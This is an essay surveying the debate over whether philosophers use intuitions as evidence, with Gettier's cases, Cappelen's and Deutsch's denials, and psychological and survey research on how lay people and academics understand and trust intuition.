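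The other source is how philosophers argue. Cappelen examined famous texts that people regard as models of arguing from intuition. He looked for three features that theorists ascribe to intuitive judgments: they come with a special experience of seeming true, they support other claims without needing support themselves, and they come solely from understanding the concepts involved. He found no sign of any of them. Thomson and Kripke, he says, thought hard about their cases and expected readers to do the same rather than answer quickly.

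Cappelen later said more explicitly that such verdicts come from what we already know. You have probably never considered whether more than 32,184 people live in Belgium, but you know that they do. Kripke says that a man who knows only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something" can still use the name to refer to Feynman. According to Cappelen, readers can see that Kripke is right because they already know a great deal about how people use names, even if they can't spell it out. This is convincing for names, because somebody usually corrects us when we call a person by the wrong one, but less convincing for Smith's case, because in daily life we seldom find out that we have mistaken a lucky true belief for knowledge.

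Max Deutsch, the third prominent denier, distinguishes a genuine counterexample from an intuitive one. He says experimental philosophers read Gettier as starting from the claim that it is intuitive that Smith lacks knowledge. Gettier never made that claim, and Deutsch thinks he didn't need it. Intuition may cause a philosopher to judge that Smith lacks knowledge without justifying that judgment.

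Deutsch's central claim in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015; reviewed by Loeb under the same title) is that philosophers support their verdicts about cases with arguments. Kripke, for instance, followed his story about Gödel with a real example. Many people's only belief about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered certain axioms about numbers, but Richard Dedekind discovered them. According to the description theory, these people are talking about Dedekind whenever they say "Peano". Kripke says they are talking about Peano and are wrong about what he did.

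This is a real argument, but it rests on a verdict about another case. Deutsch replies that every justification has to stop somewhere, and that it need not stop at a claim about what people find intuitive. He is right, but we can still ask why anyone should accept the claim where it stops.

### Gettier's "for"

Gettier's text is the hardest test for Deutsch, because people so often cite it as an appeal to intuition. Having called it "equally clear" that Smith does not know, Gettier continues with the word "for" and his remark about whose coins Smith had counted. Smith's belief is true by coincidence. Deutsch takes this as Gettier's reason for the verdict. If so, the argument is roughly this:

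1. Smith's belief is true by coincidence.
2. A belief that is true by coincidence is not knowledge.
3. Therefore Smith does not know.

Gettier never states line 2, and it isn't quite right. Suppose a woman happens to look up just as a rare eagle flies over. She saw it by coincidence, but she knows that it flew over. Line 2 must therefore cover only coincidences in how someone's evidence leads to a true belief, not coincidences in how they got the evidence. It is hard to see how anyone could justify that restriction without judging cases like the eagle and the coins. On this reading, Gettier has an argument, but its main premise needs support from verdicts much like the one the argument is supposed to establish.

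The remark may instead explain a verdict that Gettier already accepts. Someone standing in a downpour might say, "It's clearly raining, for a front has come in from the west." She is explaining the rain, not inferring it from the front. She would be inferring it if she said the same thing in a windowless room after reading a forecast. We can't tell from the sentence alone which she is doing, and we can't tell from Gettier's "for" either. But if he is only explaining the verdict, he must have had some other basis for it.

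Gettier's other case, in which he gives no reason for his verdict, favours the second reading. He says that Brown is in Barcelona "by the sheerest coincidence", but only while telling the story. The later debate also favours this reading. Philosophers proposed that Smith lacks knowledge because the facts didn't cause his belief in the right way, because there was evidence against it that he didn't have, or because he was lucky. They found problems with many of these proposals, but most still denied that Smith knows. If their verdict had depended on one of these explanations, they should have become less sure of the verdict when that explanation failed.

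In *Philosophy without Intuitions?*, Boghossian (2014) makes a similar point about Mr Truetemp. Lehrer says that Truetemp lacks knowledge because he has no idea that his thoughts about the temperature are correct. Cappelen reads this as an argument from the principle that knowledge takes more than correct information. Boghossian asks why Lehrer would need a story about a device in someone's head if he already knew that principle. One answer is that people can accept a principle without noticing that it conflicts with their theory, and a story can make them notice. Still, Lehrer seems to be using the story to support the principle, as Boghossian says.

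These readings are compatible, since an explanation can strengthen a verdict that someone already had reason to accept. *Concept Revision, Concept Application and the Role of Intuitions in Gettier Cases* also considers whether reasons like Gettier's are arguments for revising our concept of knowledge, but Gettier presents his verdict as already clear. The explanatory reading fits his text best, but it doesn't show that he treated his intuition as evidence. He could have been relying on tacit knowledge, as Cappelen would say, or have known directly that Smith lacked knowledge, as Deutsch suggests.

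### Looking for intuitions without the word

John Bengson replied to Cappelen that philosophers report intuitions in many words other than "intuition". Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any, and wrote that it seems "just obvious" that she will learn something when she does. Lewis said that talk of knowing something while possibilities of error remain "just sounds contradictory". Bengson treats Gettier's "clear" the same way, so he thinks Gettier's paper does report intuitions. A search for a single word could miss such reports, but "clear" doesn't always signal an intuition, since mathematicians also write "clearly" before steps they could easily prove.

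According to Ashton and Mizrahi, Michael Devitt objected that if Kripke had meant "pre-theoretic", he would have said so, and asked Kripke whether his judgments had seemed immediately true to him, without reasoning. Kripke said that they had. This counts against the idea that Kripke consciously reasoned his way to every verdict. But he was answering a leading question decades after the lectures, and a judgment can seem immediate even if it depends on tacit knowledge. His answer also doesn't show that he treated the fact that a judgment seemed true as his evidence for it.

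David Chalmers offered a minimal defence of the usual view that philosophers rely on intuitions. He counts a claim as an intuition if the people discussing it treat it as justified without relying on inference or on sources such as perception, whether or not it comes with any special feeling. Cappelen objects that this leaves out what makes a claim intuitive, and that if Chalmers adds that the claim must seem obvious, he brings back the experience that Cappelen couldn't find in the texts. But a claim can be obvious to a group in the sense that nobody asks for an argument, whatever they feel. Chalmers's definition therefore withstands the objection, but it requires so little that finding such claims in philosophy tells us little about why anyone accepts them.

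Nado replies that a text may rely on intuitions without mentioning them. A scientist who reports the colour of a liquid doesn't mention her visual experience, but it would be silly to conclude that she didn't use her eyes. Some premises in philosophers' arguments have no visible source other than intuition. Cappelen might attribute them to tacit knowledge, but Nado suspects that such knowledge often comes from the processes that people call intuition.

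Boghossian raises the same question with an example from Hilary Putnam. On a distant planet, the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Oscar, who lives on Earth, has an exact double on that planet, and neither knows any chemistry. Putnam judged that Oscar's word "water" doesn't apply to the liquid on the other planet. This contradicted the accepted theory that what is in a speaker's head determines what a word applies to. Putnam hadn't observed that the verdict was true, and he couldn't have inferred it from a theory that implied the opposite. Boghossian says that he tried to resist the verdict but kept feeling compelled to accept it.

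Cappelen can answer that Putnam had tacit knowledge about words that conflicted with his theory. Boghossian then asks why the tacit view should override the theory, since we give up our untaught expectations about moving objects when they conflict with physics. The best answer is probably that speakers have more authority about their own language than about how objects move. This answer helps to explain Putnam's case but not Thomson's surgeon case.

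### What philosophers do with intuitions

In *Intuitions are Used as Evidence in Philosophy*, Climenhaga (2018) argues from what philosophers do rather than the words they use. Philosophers tend to believe what they find intuitive, try to explain away intuitions that conflict with their theories, and reject a theory more confidently when they have several counterexamples of different kinds. Climenhaga thinks the best explanation is that they use intuitions as evidence.

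His essay for Oxford University Press gives an example of how someone might explain an intuition away. In a variant of Thomson's surgeon case, an army medic secretly kills one soldier to save five. A philosopher who thinks the medic acted rightly might say that the killing seems wrong only because we confuse the medic's situation with ordinary ones, in which such killings would scare people away from doctors. The philosopher would have little reason to say this unless the intuition would otherwise count against their theory.

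Those who deny that philosophers rely on intuitions can explain why philosophers collect counterexamples. One genuine counterexample refutes a theory, but people who might be wrong about Smith have reason to look for others, whatever their evidence about Smith is. The practice of explaining away intuitions is harder for deniers to accommodate. Cappelen calls it a waste of time and blames it on philosophers' false beliefs about their own method. But his thesis was about what philosophers actually do, and he admits that many of them do this. He could reply that the habit is recent and that the classic arguments don't depend on it.

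In 2021 Andow suggested another way to understand such habits. He imagines a thinker who wants others to understand her ideas but isn't trying to persuade them. She would still describe cases, say which familiar beliefs her view preserves, and present puzzles as clashes between attractive claims. Philosophers' intuitions might also help to explain a view and its appeal without being evidence for it. Andow claims only that this account is somewhat plausible, and it fits many uses of examples. It fits Gettier less well, because he used his story to refute a theory. Andow can say that Smith's ignorance, rather than anyone's intuition, refutes the theory, but we would still need to know what supports the claim that Smith is ignorant.

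### Testing Deutsch's arguments

Deutsch wrote that if people in other cultures disagree with Gettier's verdict about Smith, they ought to accept it once they have considered the arguments for it. An experiment with Polish, Indian, Spanish and American participants tested whether such arguments persuade people. Participants judged a Gettier case by choosing between "really knows" and "only believes". Before judging, some read the kind of reasons Deutsch cites for denying that the person knows, and others read an argument that the person does know.

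The arguments made no statistically significant difference to the verdicts in any of the four countries. The researcher concluded that people find Deutsch's arguments persuasive only if they are already disposed to have the matching intuition. Among those who read no argument, the Spanish participants differed significantly from both the Indians and the Americans, who did not differ significantly from each other.

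The result doesn't show that the arguments are bad. Many people are unmoved by a correct explanation of the gambler's fallacy, and a short questionnaire may give people little chance to change their minds. The study could also have missed a small effect. But Deutsch's arguments are not technical, and if they supported the verdict independently of intuition, one would expect them to persuade at least some people who lacked the intuition. If they convince only people who already agree, they probably explain the verdict rather than establish it, which is also the more natural reading of Gettier's "for".

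Stępińska reviews this experiment, by Tomasz Wysocki, along with two by Horvath and Wiegmann from 2023. She points out that such studies only had people choose between two answers. She therefore added a qualitative study of the conscious thinking that leads people to a verdict on a Gettier case or makes them change it. That is closer to what the dispute requires, because two people who choose the same answer may have reached it in different ways.

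### What would follow for surveys

Cappelen concludes that experimental philosophy is "an enormous mistake". He imagines that people in Uruguay stop believing some philosophical claim after eating pizza. This would matter, he says, if our evidence for the claim were that we believe it. But when Thomson argues that it is wrong to kidnap someone and connect them to a sick violinist who needs their body to survive, he thinks her evidence is that it is wrong, and he can't see how a questionnaire could bear on that. Deutsch is friendlier to experimental philosophy. He thinks surveys can help people from different cultures understand and respect each other, but can't help settle philosophical questions.

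Even if both are right about what the evidence is, surveys can still be relevant, because disagreement among careful people is a reason to doubt any one person's verdict on Smith. If five careful cashiers count the same till and get different totals, the accountant needs a reason to trust any one count before relying on it. For Nado, it matters whether philosophers' verdicts come from the same psychological sources as lay people's, not whether anybody calls those sources intuition.

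The deniers do weaken the restrictionist challenge, because disagreement in a survey should reduce our confidence in a verdict by less if the verdict also has good arguments behind it, as Kripke's does. Butković, in *The 'Arguments Instead of Intuitions' Account of TE*, reports Deutsch's stronger view that the challenge requires intuitions to be essential to philosophers' case or their only evidence. That is too strong, because losing part of the evidence can still matter.

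The deniers' view would also change what it means for ordinary people to think like philosophers. If Gettier's evidence was the fact that Smith does not know, lay people could reason as he did by rejecting a theory because of that fact, without treating their own reactions as evidence. Ana, who points out that Smith counted the wrong man's coins, might then be closer to philosophers' practice than Ben, who can only say that it doesn't seem like knowledge to him. A survey could compare the two kinds of response by asking people for their reasons and then seeing whether they keep their verdict when someone rebuts those reasons.

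## What ordinary people and psychologists mean by intuition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people use the word "intuition" more broadly in everyday English than philosophers do. For example, a mother may have an intuition that her son is innocent of a crime, and an archaeologist may have one about where an ancient site lies. Both draw on long experience, and neither claim would seem true to a stranger who merely understood it. Psychologists also count such judgments as intuitions. So when people say they trust their intuitions, they may be talking about something quite different from a philosopher's reaction to Gettier's story.

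### Rules of thumb, fast thinking and trained recognition

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied quick judgments that people make by rule of thumb. In their best-known example, from 1983, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. When asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, most people choose the second. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how well each description fits Linda, which is easy, instead of how probable it is.

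This is fairly close to what philosophers call an intuition. The answer is a claim that comes without conscious reasoning and can still appeal to people who know it is wrong. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote that he knew the right answer, but that a little homunculus in his head kept jumping up and down and shouting that Linda couldn't just be a bank teller. Bealer similarly says that the naive comprehension axiom still seems true to him, though he knows it is false. The main difference is that elementary probability theory settles the question about Linda, while nothing comparable settles whether Smith knows about the coins.

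Many psychologists fit such judgments into a larger theory that people process information in two ways. Intuitive processes are fast, automatic and largely unconscious, while analytic processes are slow, deliberate and conscious. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once as the price of the ball, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. Working through the problem gives the correct answer, five cents.

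In this sense, intuition is a way of thinking rather than a judgment. It can guide how a driver steers as well as produce an answer. It is also fast by definition, whereas an intuition in the philosophers' sense need not be. The law of logic that Bealer uses as an example seems true only after a moment's thought.

Some psychologists doubt that all fast thinking is of one kind. In 2007 Pretz and Totz distinguished three kinds of intuition, based on emotional reactions, inferences that have become automatic with time, and an overall impression of many cues. Glöckner and Witteman proposed a different list of four processes in 2010 and concluded that "intuition" is an umbrella term.

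The philosopher Jennifer Nagel has used the two-process theory to explain verdicts about knowledge. According to Landes (2020), in *Philosophy and Philosophy*, she proposes that these verdicts come from the specialised mental system people use to work out what others are thinking. It works quickly and automatically, and everybody uses it daily. If Nagel is right, lay people's verdicts on Smith have the same source as philosophers', even if lay people would never call them intuitions.

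The psychologist Gary Klein studied how experienced people make decisions when they have no time to compare options. In one of his stories, a fire lieutenant whose crew was hosing a kitchen fire felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed soon afterwards because the main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant credited a sixth sense. It emerged only later, when he went over the events with Klein, that the room had been hotter and quieter than it should have been in a kitchen fire. Experienced nurses can similarly recognise that a newborn has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without consciously weighing the evidence.

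The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes judgments like these from the intuitions that matter in philosophy, and suggests that some of these judgments may be a kind of perception. A trained nurse might see that a baby is ill much as anyone sees that a tomato is red. Her judgment is also about one particular baby, it doesn't seem to her that the baby had to be ill, and a laboratory test can show whether she was right.

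| Sense | Speed | Feeling | Typical content | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment by rule of thumb | Fast | The answer feels right, sometimes even after correction | An estimate, such as how likely something is | Calculation or counting |
| Fast side of two-process theories | Fast by definition | None required | Answers, impressions and actions | Depends on the task |
| Recognition from long practice | Usually fast | Often a sense that something is wrong or familiar | The situation at hand | What happens next, or a test |
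| Philosophers' sense | Often fast, but may need reflection | The claim seems true, and on some accounts seems necessary | Verdicts on cases, and general principles | Mostly arguments and other intuitions |

### How ordinary people describe acting intuitively

None of these definitions came from ordinary people. Earlier researchers had asked managers, or people who considered themselves highly intuitive, whose answers might not be typical. *More than meets the gut* (Loureiro, Garcia-Marques and Wegener, 2024) reports three studies of what a wider range of people understand by intuition and by analysis. The studies used a method designed for ideas, such as love or nostalgia, that have no set of conditions every example must meet. Researchers collect the features people mention and find out which ones people consider most typical.

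For the first study, Loureiro and colleagues recruited 209 North Americans online. They asked 103 of them to write down everything that describes what it means to "act intuitively", and the other 106 to do the same for "act analytically". The participants produced 350 descriptions of intuition and 428 of analysis. Two researchers grouped descriptions with similar meanings, which left 35 features of intuition and 19 of analysis.

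In the second study, 97 other North Americans rated how closely each of the 35 features was related to their own view of acting intuitively, from 1 ("not at all related") to 8 ("extremely related"). Another 102 people rated the features of analysis. The table gives the eleven highest-rated features of intuition and four lower-rated ones.

| Rank | Feature of acting intuitively | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
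| 1 | Following your gut | 6.82 |
| 2 | Acting based on what feels right | 6.81 |
| 3 | Following your instinct | 6.69 |
| 4 | Acting based on what's natural | 6.26 |
| 5 | Avoiding what feels wrong | 6.26 |
| 6 | Trusting yourself | 6.21 |
| 7 | Going with one's first impression | 6.18 |
| 8 | Acting automatically and effortlessly | 6.10 |
| 9 | Using your senses | 6.10 |
| 10 | Acting based on feelings and emotions | 6.05 |
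| 11 | Acting based on unexplained knowledge | 6.01 |
| 25 | Acting based on prior experience | 5.10 |
| 29 | Acting without reasoning or logic | 4.71 |
| 33 | Acting thoughtfully | 4.28 |
| 35 | Disregarding objective and concrete facts | 4.05 |

Loureiro and colleagues then used factor analysis to find groups of features that the same people tended to rate high or low together. The features of analysis formed a single group, but those of intuition formed two. One describes an automatic, emotional and non-logical process, and includes following your gut and acting without thinking. The other describes a holistic process that can help solve problems, and includes thinking abstractly, drawing on prior experience and focusing on the big picture. The average rating was 5.61 for the automatic and emotional features and 5.15 for the holistic ones. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated,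 so someone who considered gut feelings central to intuition was about as likely as anyone else to consider the big picture central.

The third study tested 126 Ohio State University students in a laboratory. They saw all 54 features one at a time and had to decide as quickly as possible whether each described acting intuitively or acting analytically. They assigned the more central features of intuition to intuition 80% of the time, but the less central ones only 58% of the time, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. When they rated the features afterwards, the gap between the two groups of features was much wider than before, with averages of 6.63 for the automatic and emotional features and 4.80 for the holistic ones.

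Loureiro and colleagues suggest that seeing both lists may have led the students to think of intuition as the opposite of analysis. That seems likely, since someone who has to choose between "intuitively" and "analytically" will naturally count acting thoughtfully as analytic. Researchers often present intuition and analysis as alternatives, which may make the holistic side of the everyday idea easy to miss.

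The 35 features do not include a claim seeming true, let alone seeming necessary. "Acting based on unexplained knowledge" and "going with one's first impression" come closest. The ninth feature, using your senses, conflicts with how philosophers use the word "intuition", which excludes what people learn by looking. But the participants had described how people act, so they had little reason to mention claims. If the researchers had asked about having an intuition that something is true, the list might have been different. Loureiro and colleagues also point out that their results show how people think about intuition, not what happens when they have an intuition. A person can hear the difference between a major and a minor chord without having words for it, and people could likewise have intellectual seemings without having words for them.

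### How academics use the word

Cappelen also looked at everyday English in his case against the idea that philosophers rely on intuitions. According to Andow, Cappelen found that people outside philosophy typically apply the word "intuitive" to things like operating systems, dance partnerships and chess playing, and hardly ever to claims. Philosophers often apply it to claims. Andow pointed out that philosophers should be compared with other academics before concluding from this difference that they have their own sense of the word.

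He searched transcripts of 160 lectures from British universities and found "intuition" or a related word in only 15. Leaving aside the philosophy lectures and one speaker whose English was poor, he had 25 uses to classify, some of them under more than one heading:

- About 13 indicated that a judgment needed no elaborate reasoning, or that an explanation was meant to be easy to follow. A statistics lecturer told students they should be "intuitively confident" that asking a thousand people how they had voted would give a good idea of an election result.
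- About 12 were about method, and most of these were unfavourable. A lecturer in applied linguistics said that people in the field had lost interest in native speakers' intuitions and wanted to know what speakers actually do.
- About seven implied that intuition can mislead, as when an economist warned that a result would seem counterintuitive.
- About six treated being intuitive as a point in a claim's favour.

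Most of the 25 uses concerned claims, a kind of use Cappelen had found very rare in everyday English. So did 72% of the uses in Andow's sample of linguistics articles, 62% of those in finance and 46% of those in law. In 63% of the law uses, the writers were describing what people in general find intuitive, for example that someone who commits a murder or a theft should be punished. Jonathan Tallant had already found that physicists often call results and explanations intuitive, and that they also speak of working on a subject until they "get some intuition" about it.

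Andow suggests that academics share a core set of uses of "intuition" and "intuitive" that are rare or absent in everyday English. They call claims intuitive, describe intuition as an ability that produces such claims, and offer "the intuition" behind a theory to help people understand it. The writers in his sample rarely seemed to treat a claim's being intuitive as a reason to accept it or a theory it supports. Andow warns that explaining a theory through intuitions can still be harmful, because students may accept a theory on less evidence if a lecturer has made it feel natural.

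His results count against the idea that only philosophers call claims intuitive. They are less informative about whether philosophers are unusual in using intuitions as evidence, because he relied on Cappelen's informal survey of philosophy instead of classifying a sample of it in the same way. If a matching sample showed that philosophers offer intuitions as reasons much more often than lawyers or economists do, the way they talk about intuitions would be distinctive.

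### Devitt on the ordinary meaning

Michael Devitt doubts that most philosophers use "intuition" in a special sense. In a 2015 article that Ashton and Mizrahi quote, he gives the word's ordinary meaning as "immediate judgment, without reasoning or inference". He says we should assume that philosophers mean the same unless there is persuasive evidence otherwise. According to Landes, Devitt accepts that a few philosophers, including Bealer, use the word in a narrower sense. But he thinks most disputes about what intuitions are resemble a scientific dispute about what trees are, in which the two sides mean the same by "tree" but have different theories of trees.

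The ratings that Loureiro and colleagues collected partly support Devitt's definition. Lay people gave high scores to first impressions, acting automatically and unexplained knowledge, all of which fit a judgment that comes without reasoning. Devitt's definition also covers the immediate judgments people make by looking, so the high score for using your senses is a problem for philosophers who exclude perception but not for him. But his definition doesn't mention feelings, and lay people rated gut feelings and what feels right highest. "Acting without reasoning or logic", which sounds most like his definition, ranked only 29th of 35.

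This test is not decisive, because Devitt was defining a kind of judgment and the participants were describing a way of acting. He could also say that a gut feeling is just what an immediate judgment feels like. Testing his definition properly would require asking people about times when they had an intuition that something was true, and whether they would still call it an intuition if they had reasoned their way to it.

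Landes objects to Devitt's starting assumption. Many words have several established meanings, some of which only specialists know. For example, "bank" can refer to a building, a company or a store of blood. Anyone who looked for a single meaning that covers all these uses would find only something as vague as "connected with storage or safekeeping". Landes thinks Williamson made this mistake when he compared very different uses of "intuition" and concluded that they have little in common except an inclination to believe something.

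Landes also found philosophers who say they use the word in their own way. John Bengson uses examples to direct readers to a mental state that he thinks resembles perception, and says that whether to call it "intuition" or "insight" is merely a question of terminology. Weinberg and colleagues introduced their definition, a spontaneous judgment about a specific case, with the words "as we use the notion". Kirk Ludwig, who defines intuitions by competence with concepts, wrote that his use clearly differed from theirs.

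Landes is right about these writers, but they specialize in the debate about intuitions, and Devitt's claim is about philosophers in general. Someone who writes "intuitively, Smith does not know" in a paper about knowledge may well be using the word in its everyday sense, even if Bengson is not. The disagreement affects which comparison with lay people is fair. If most philosophers mean only an immediate judgment, ordinary people obviously have intuitions too. But if most philosophers mean the state Bengson describes, lay people's use of the same word is very weak evidence that they have intuitions in that sense.

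Devitt has another reason to resist a sharp division between philosophers' intuitions and everyone else's. He denies that anyone has a priori knowledge, meaning knowledge that doesn't depend on experience. On his view, then, if a philosopher's verdict on Smith has any value as evidence, that value must come from experience, as it does for the archaeologist's hunch.

### Whether people trust their intuitions

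People could have intuitions in any of these senses without regarding them as evidence. In their second and third studies, Loureiro and colleagues used a rough measure of trust in intuition, the Faith in Intuition questionnaire. People rate how much they rely on their intuition and how confident they are in it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 3.09 for the online participants and 3.43 for the students, so neither group was especially trusting or distrustful. Trust in intuition was also almost unrelated to how much people enjoyed hard thinking.

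Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds*, compared intuition with other ways of making a decision. They questioned 3,517 adults in 12 countries and 13 languages, including members of two Indigenous communities in the Amazon, the Shipibo in Peru and the Shiwiar in Ecuador. Participants read up to six stories about everyday dilemmas. In one, José can buy either an orchard or a herd of animals for his family. In another, Marcos has to decide whether to help a neighbour prepare his field, although his own harvest will suffer if he does.

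The participants chose among four ways of deciding: following a gut feeling, reasoning alone, taking friends' advice, or taking the most common advice from strangers. In the first stage of the research, each description said the person would follow that one source even if the others conflicted with it. In every sample at this stage, reasoning alone was the most popular choice (37% to 60%) and gut feeling came second (from 23% in China to 40% in Canada). When participants had to say which way was wisest, reasoning again came first in most samples (36% to 61%) and gut feeling second (15% to 36%).

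In a later stage, Grossmann and colleagues left out the statement that the person would ignore the other sources. People still preferred reasoning everywhere except India, where a sample of only 56 preferred gut feeling. In the two Indigenous communities, interviewers used a shorter version with two stories, and people also preferred relying on themselves to taking advice. Most of the statistical tests examined this preference for self-reliance and combined gut feeling with reasoning, so the research provides less detailed evidence about the choice between those two.

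So a substantial minority in many societies would follow a gut feeling, even against their own reasoning. But this doesn't show that they treat it as evidence, as philosophers do. José's feeling about the orchard may just reflect which purchase he would be happier with. If so, he can rely on it as a good guide to what he wants without supposing that it reveals anything else. Marcos's case is closer to a moral intuition, but the participants were still choosing how he should decide. They didn't have to say whether refusing to help would be wrong, or why.

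Oktar and Lombrozo's *Deciding to be authentic* (2022) provides evidence that people sometimes prefer intuition for a different reason. In the first of its five experiments, 654 participants recommended intuition for some kinds of decision and deliberation for others. Oktar and Lombrozo argue that people associate intuitive choices with authenticity, and so favour intuition when it matters to be true to oneself. Someone who follows her intuition for this reason may not think it is well informed, and may only want the decision to be her own.

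People seem to favour deliberation when they judge other people's thinking. In *Even Intuitive Thinkers Prefer Deliberative Thinkers*, presented at a conference in May, Raoelison and De Neys (2026) reported that 241 participants rated six profiles of people who relied on either intuition or deliberation and who varied in accuracy. The participants rated deliberation higher. This fits the results from the 12 countries, but people can prefer deliberation and still give an intuition some weight.

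None of these researchers asked whether the fact that a claim seems true is a reason to believe it, so their results don't show whether lay people would treat their own reaction to Gettier's story as evidence. The explanations that some students wrote beside their answers in the 2001 survey don't show this either. A student who mentions Jill's stolen Buick may be stating what she based her verdict on, or explaining a verdict she had already reached. The same uncertainty applies to Gettier's own remark about the coins.

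In a more direct test, researchers would show people the different answers Ana and Ben gave about Smith and ask whether Ana and Ben had each given any reason for their verdict. They would also ask participants whether they would be less sure of their own verdict if a friend reported the opposite reaction. Researchers could then replace Smith with a moral case, a sum and a question about the population of Belgium, to see whether people think such reactions count for more on some subjects than on others.

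### Whether philosophers' intuitions come from training

Philosophers may be unusual because of their education. Training could have led them to particular verdicts, given them a distinctive experience of claims seeming true, or taught them to treat such experiences as evidence. Some of these possibilities have better evidence than others.

The best evidence concerns verdicts. According to Daily Nous, researchers who followed philosophy students in Warsaw concluded that the students differed from others on certain cases because they had learned the standard interpretation of those cases. A student could learn the verdict that Smith does not know just as one learns a historical date. That would explain the student's verdict even if the case struck the student the same way as before, and it would give no reason to think the verdict is right.

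It is less plausible that training creates the experience. Williamson has spent his career in philosophy and reports no intellectual seemings beyond an inclination to believe, so training is apparently not enough to produce them. (Landes suggests investigating whether philosophers disagree about this because their minds work differently.) Training in philosophy doesn't seem necessary either. Gould was a palaeontologist, and the wrong answer about Linda still appealed to him after he had rejected it. People who have never studied philosophy can also find the principle about the heap of sand appealing, even when they see where it leads. The best reply to the suggestion that philosophers' intuitions are only a product of their training is that untrained people have such experiences too, so students may just be learning a name for something they already experienced.

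The habit of using such experiences as evidence is more likely to be something philosophers learn. Teachers encourage beginners to say how a case strikes them, and after a few years "that seems wrong to me" may feel like an obvious contribution to an argument. Nothing on the lay list of features resembles this practice. But lay people also say "that just seems wrong" when they argue about morality, so philosophers may only have extended an everyday habit to stranger cases and more subjects.

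Even if philosophers' intuitions come from training, they could still be reliable. A nurse's ability to recognise sepsis comes entirely from training and experience, which make it more reliable. Andow (2018), in *Why Don’t Philosophers Do Their Intuition Practice?*, points out that philosophers who make this comparison should expect practice to improve their intuitions further, yet they don't practise them. Perhaps they don't think of intuition as a skill, or can't see how to practise without the kind of feedback a nurse gets from lab results.

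A study of this habit would have to begin before students' first philosophy course. Researchers could show them an argument against a principle they found obvious, such as the one about the heap, and ask whether the principle still seemed true and whether that was any reason to keep believing it. If only their answers to the second question changed over the years, training would have taught them to treat an experience they already had as evidence.
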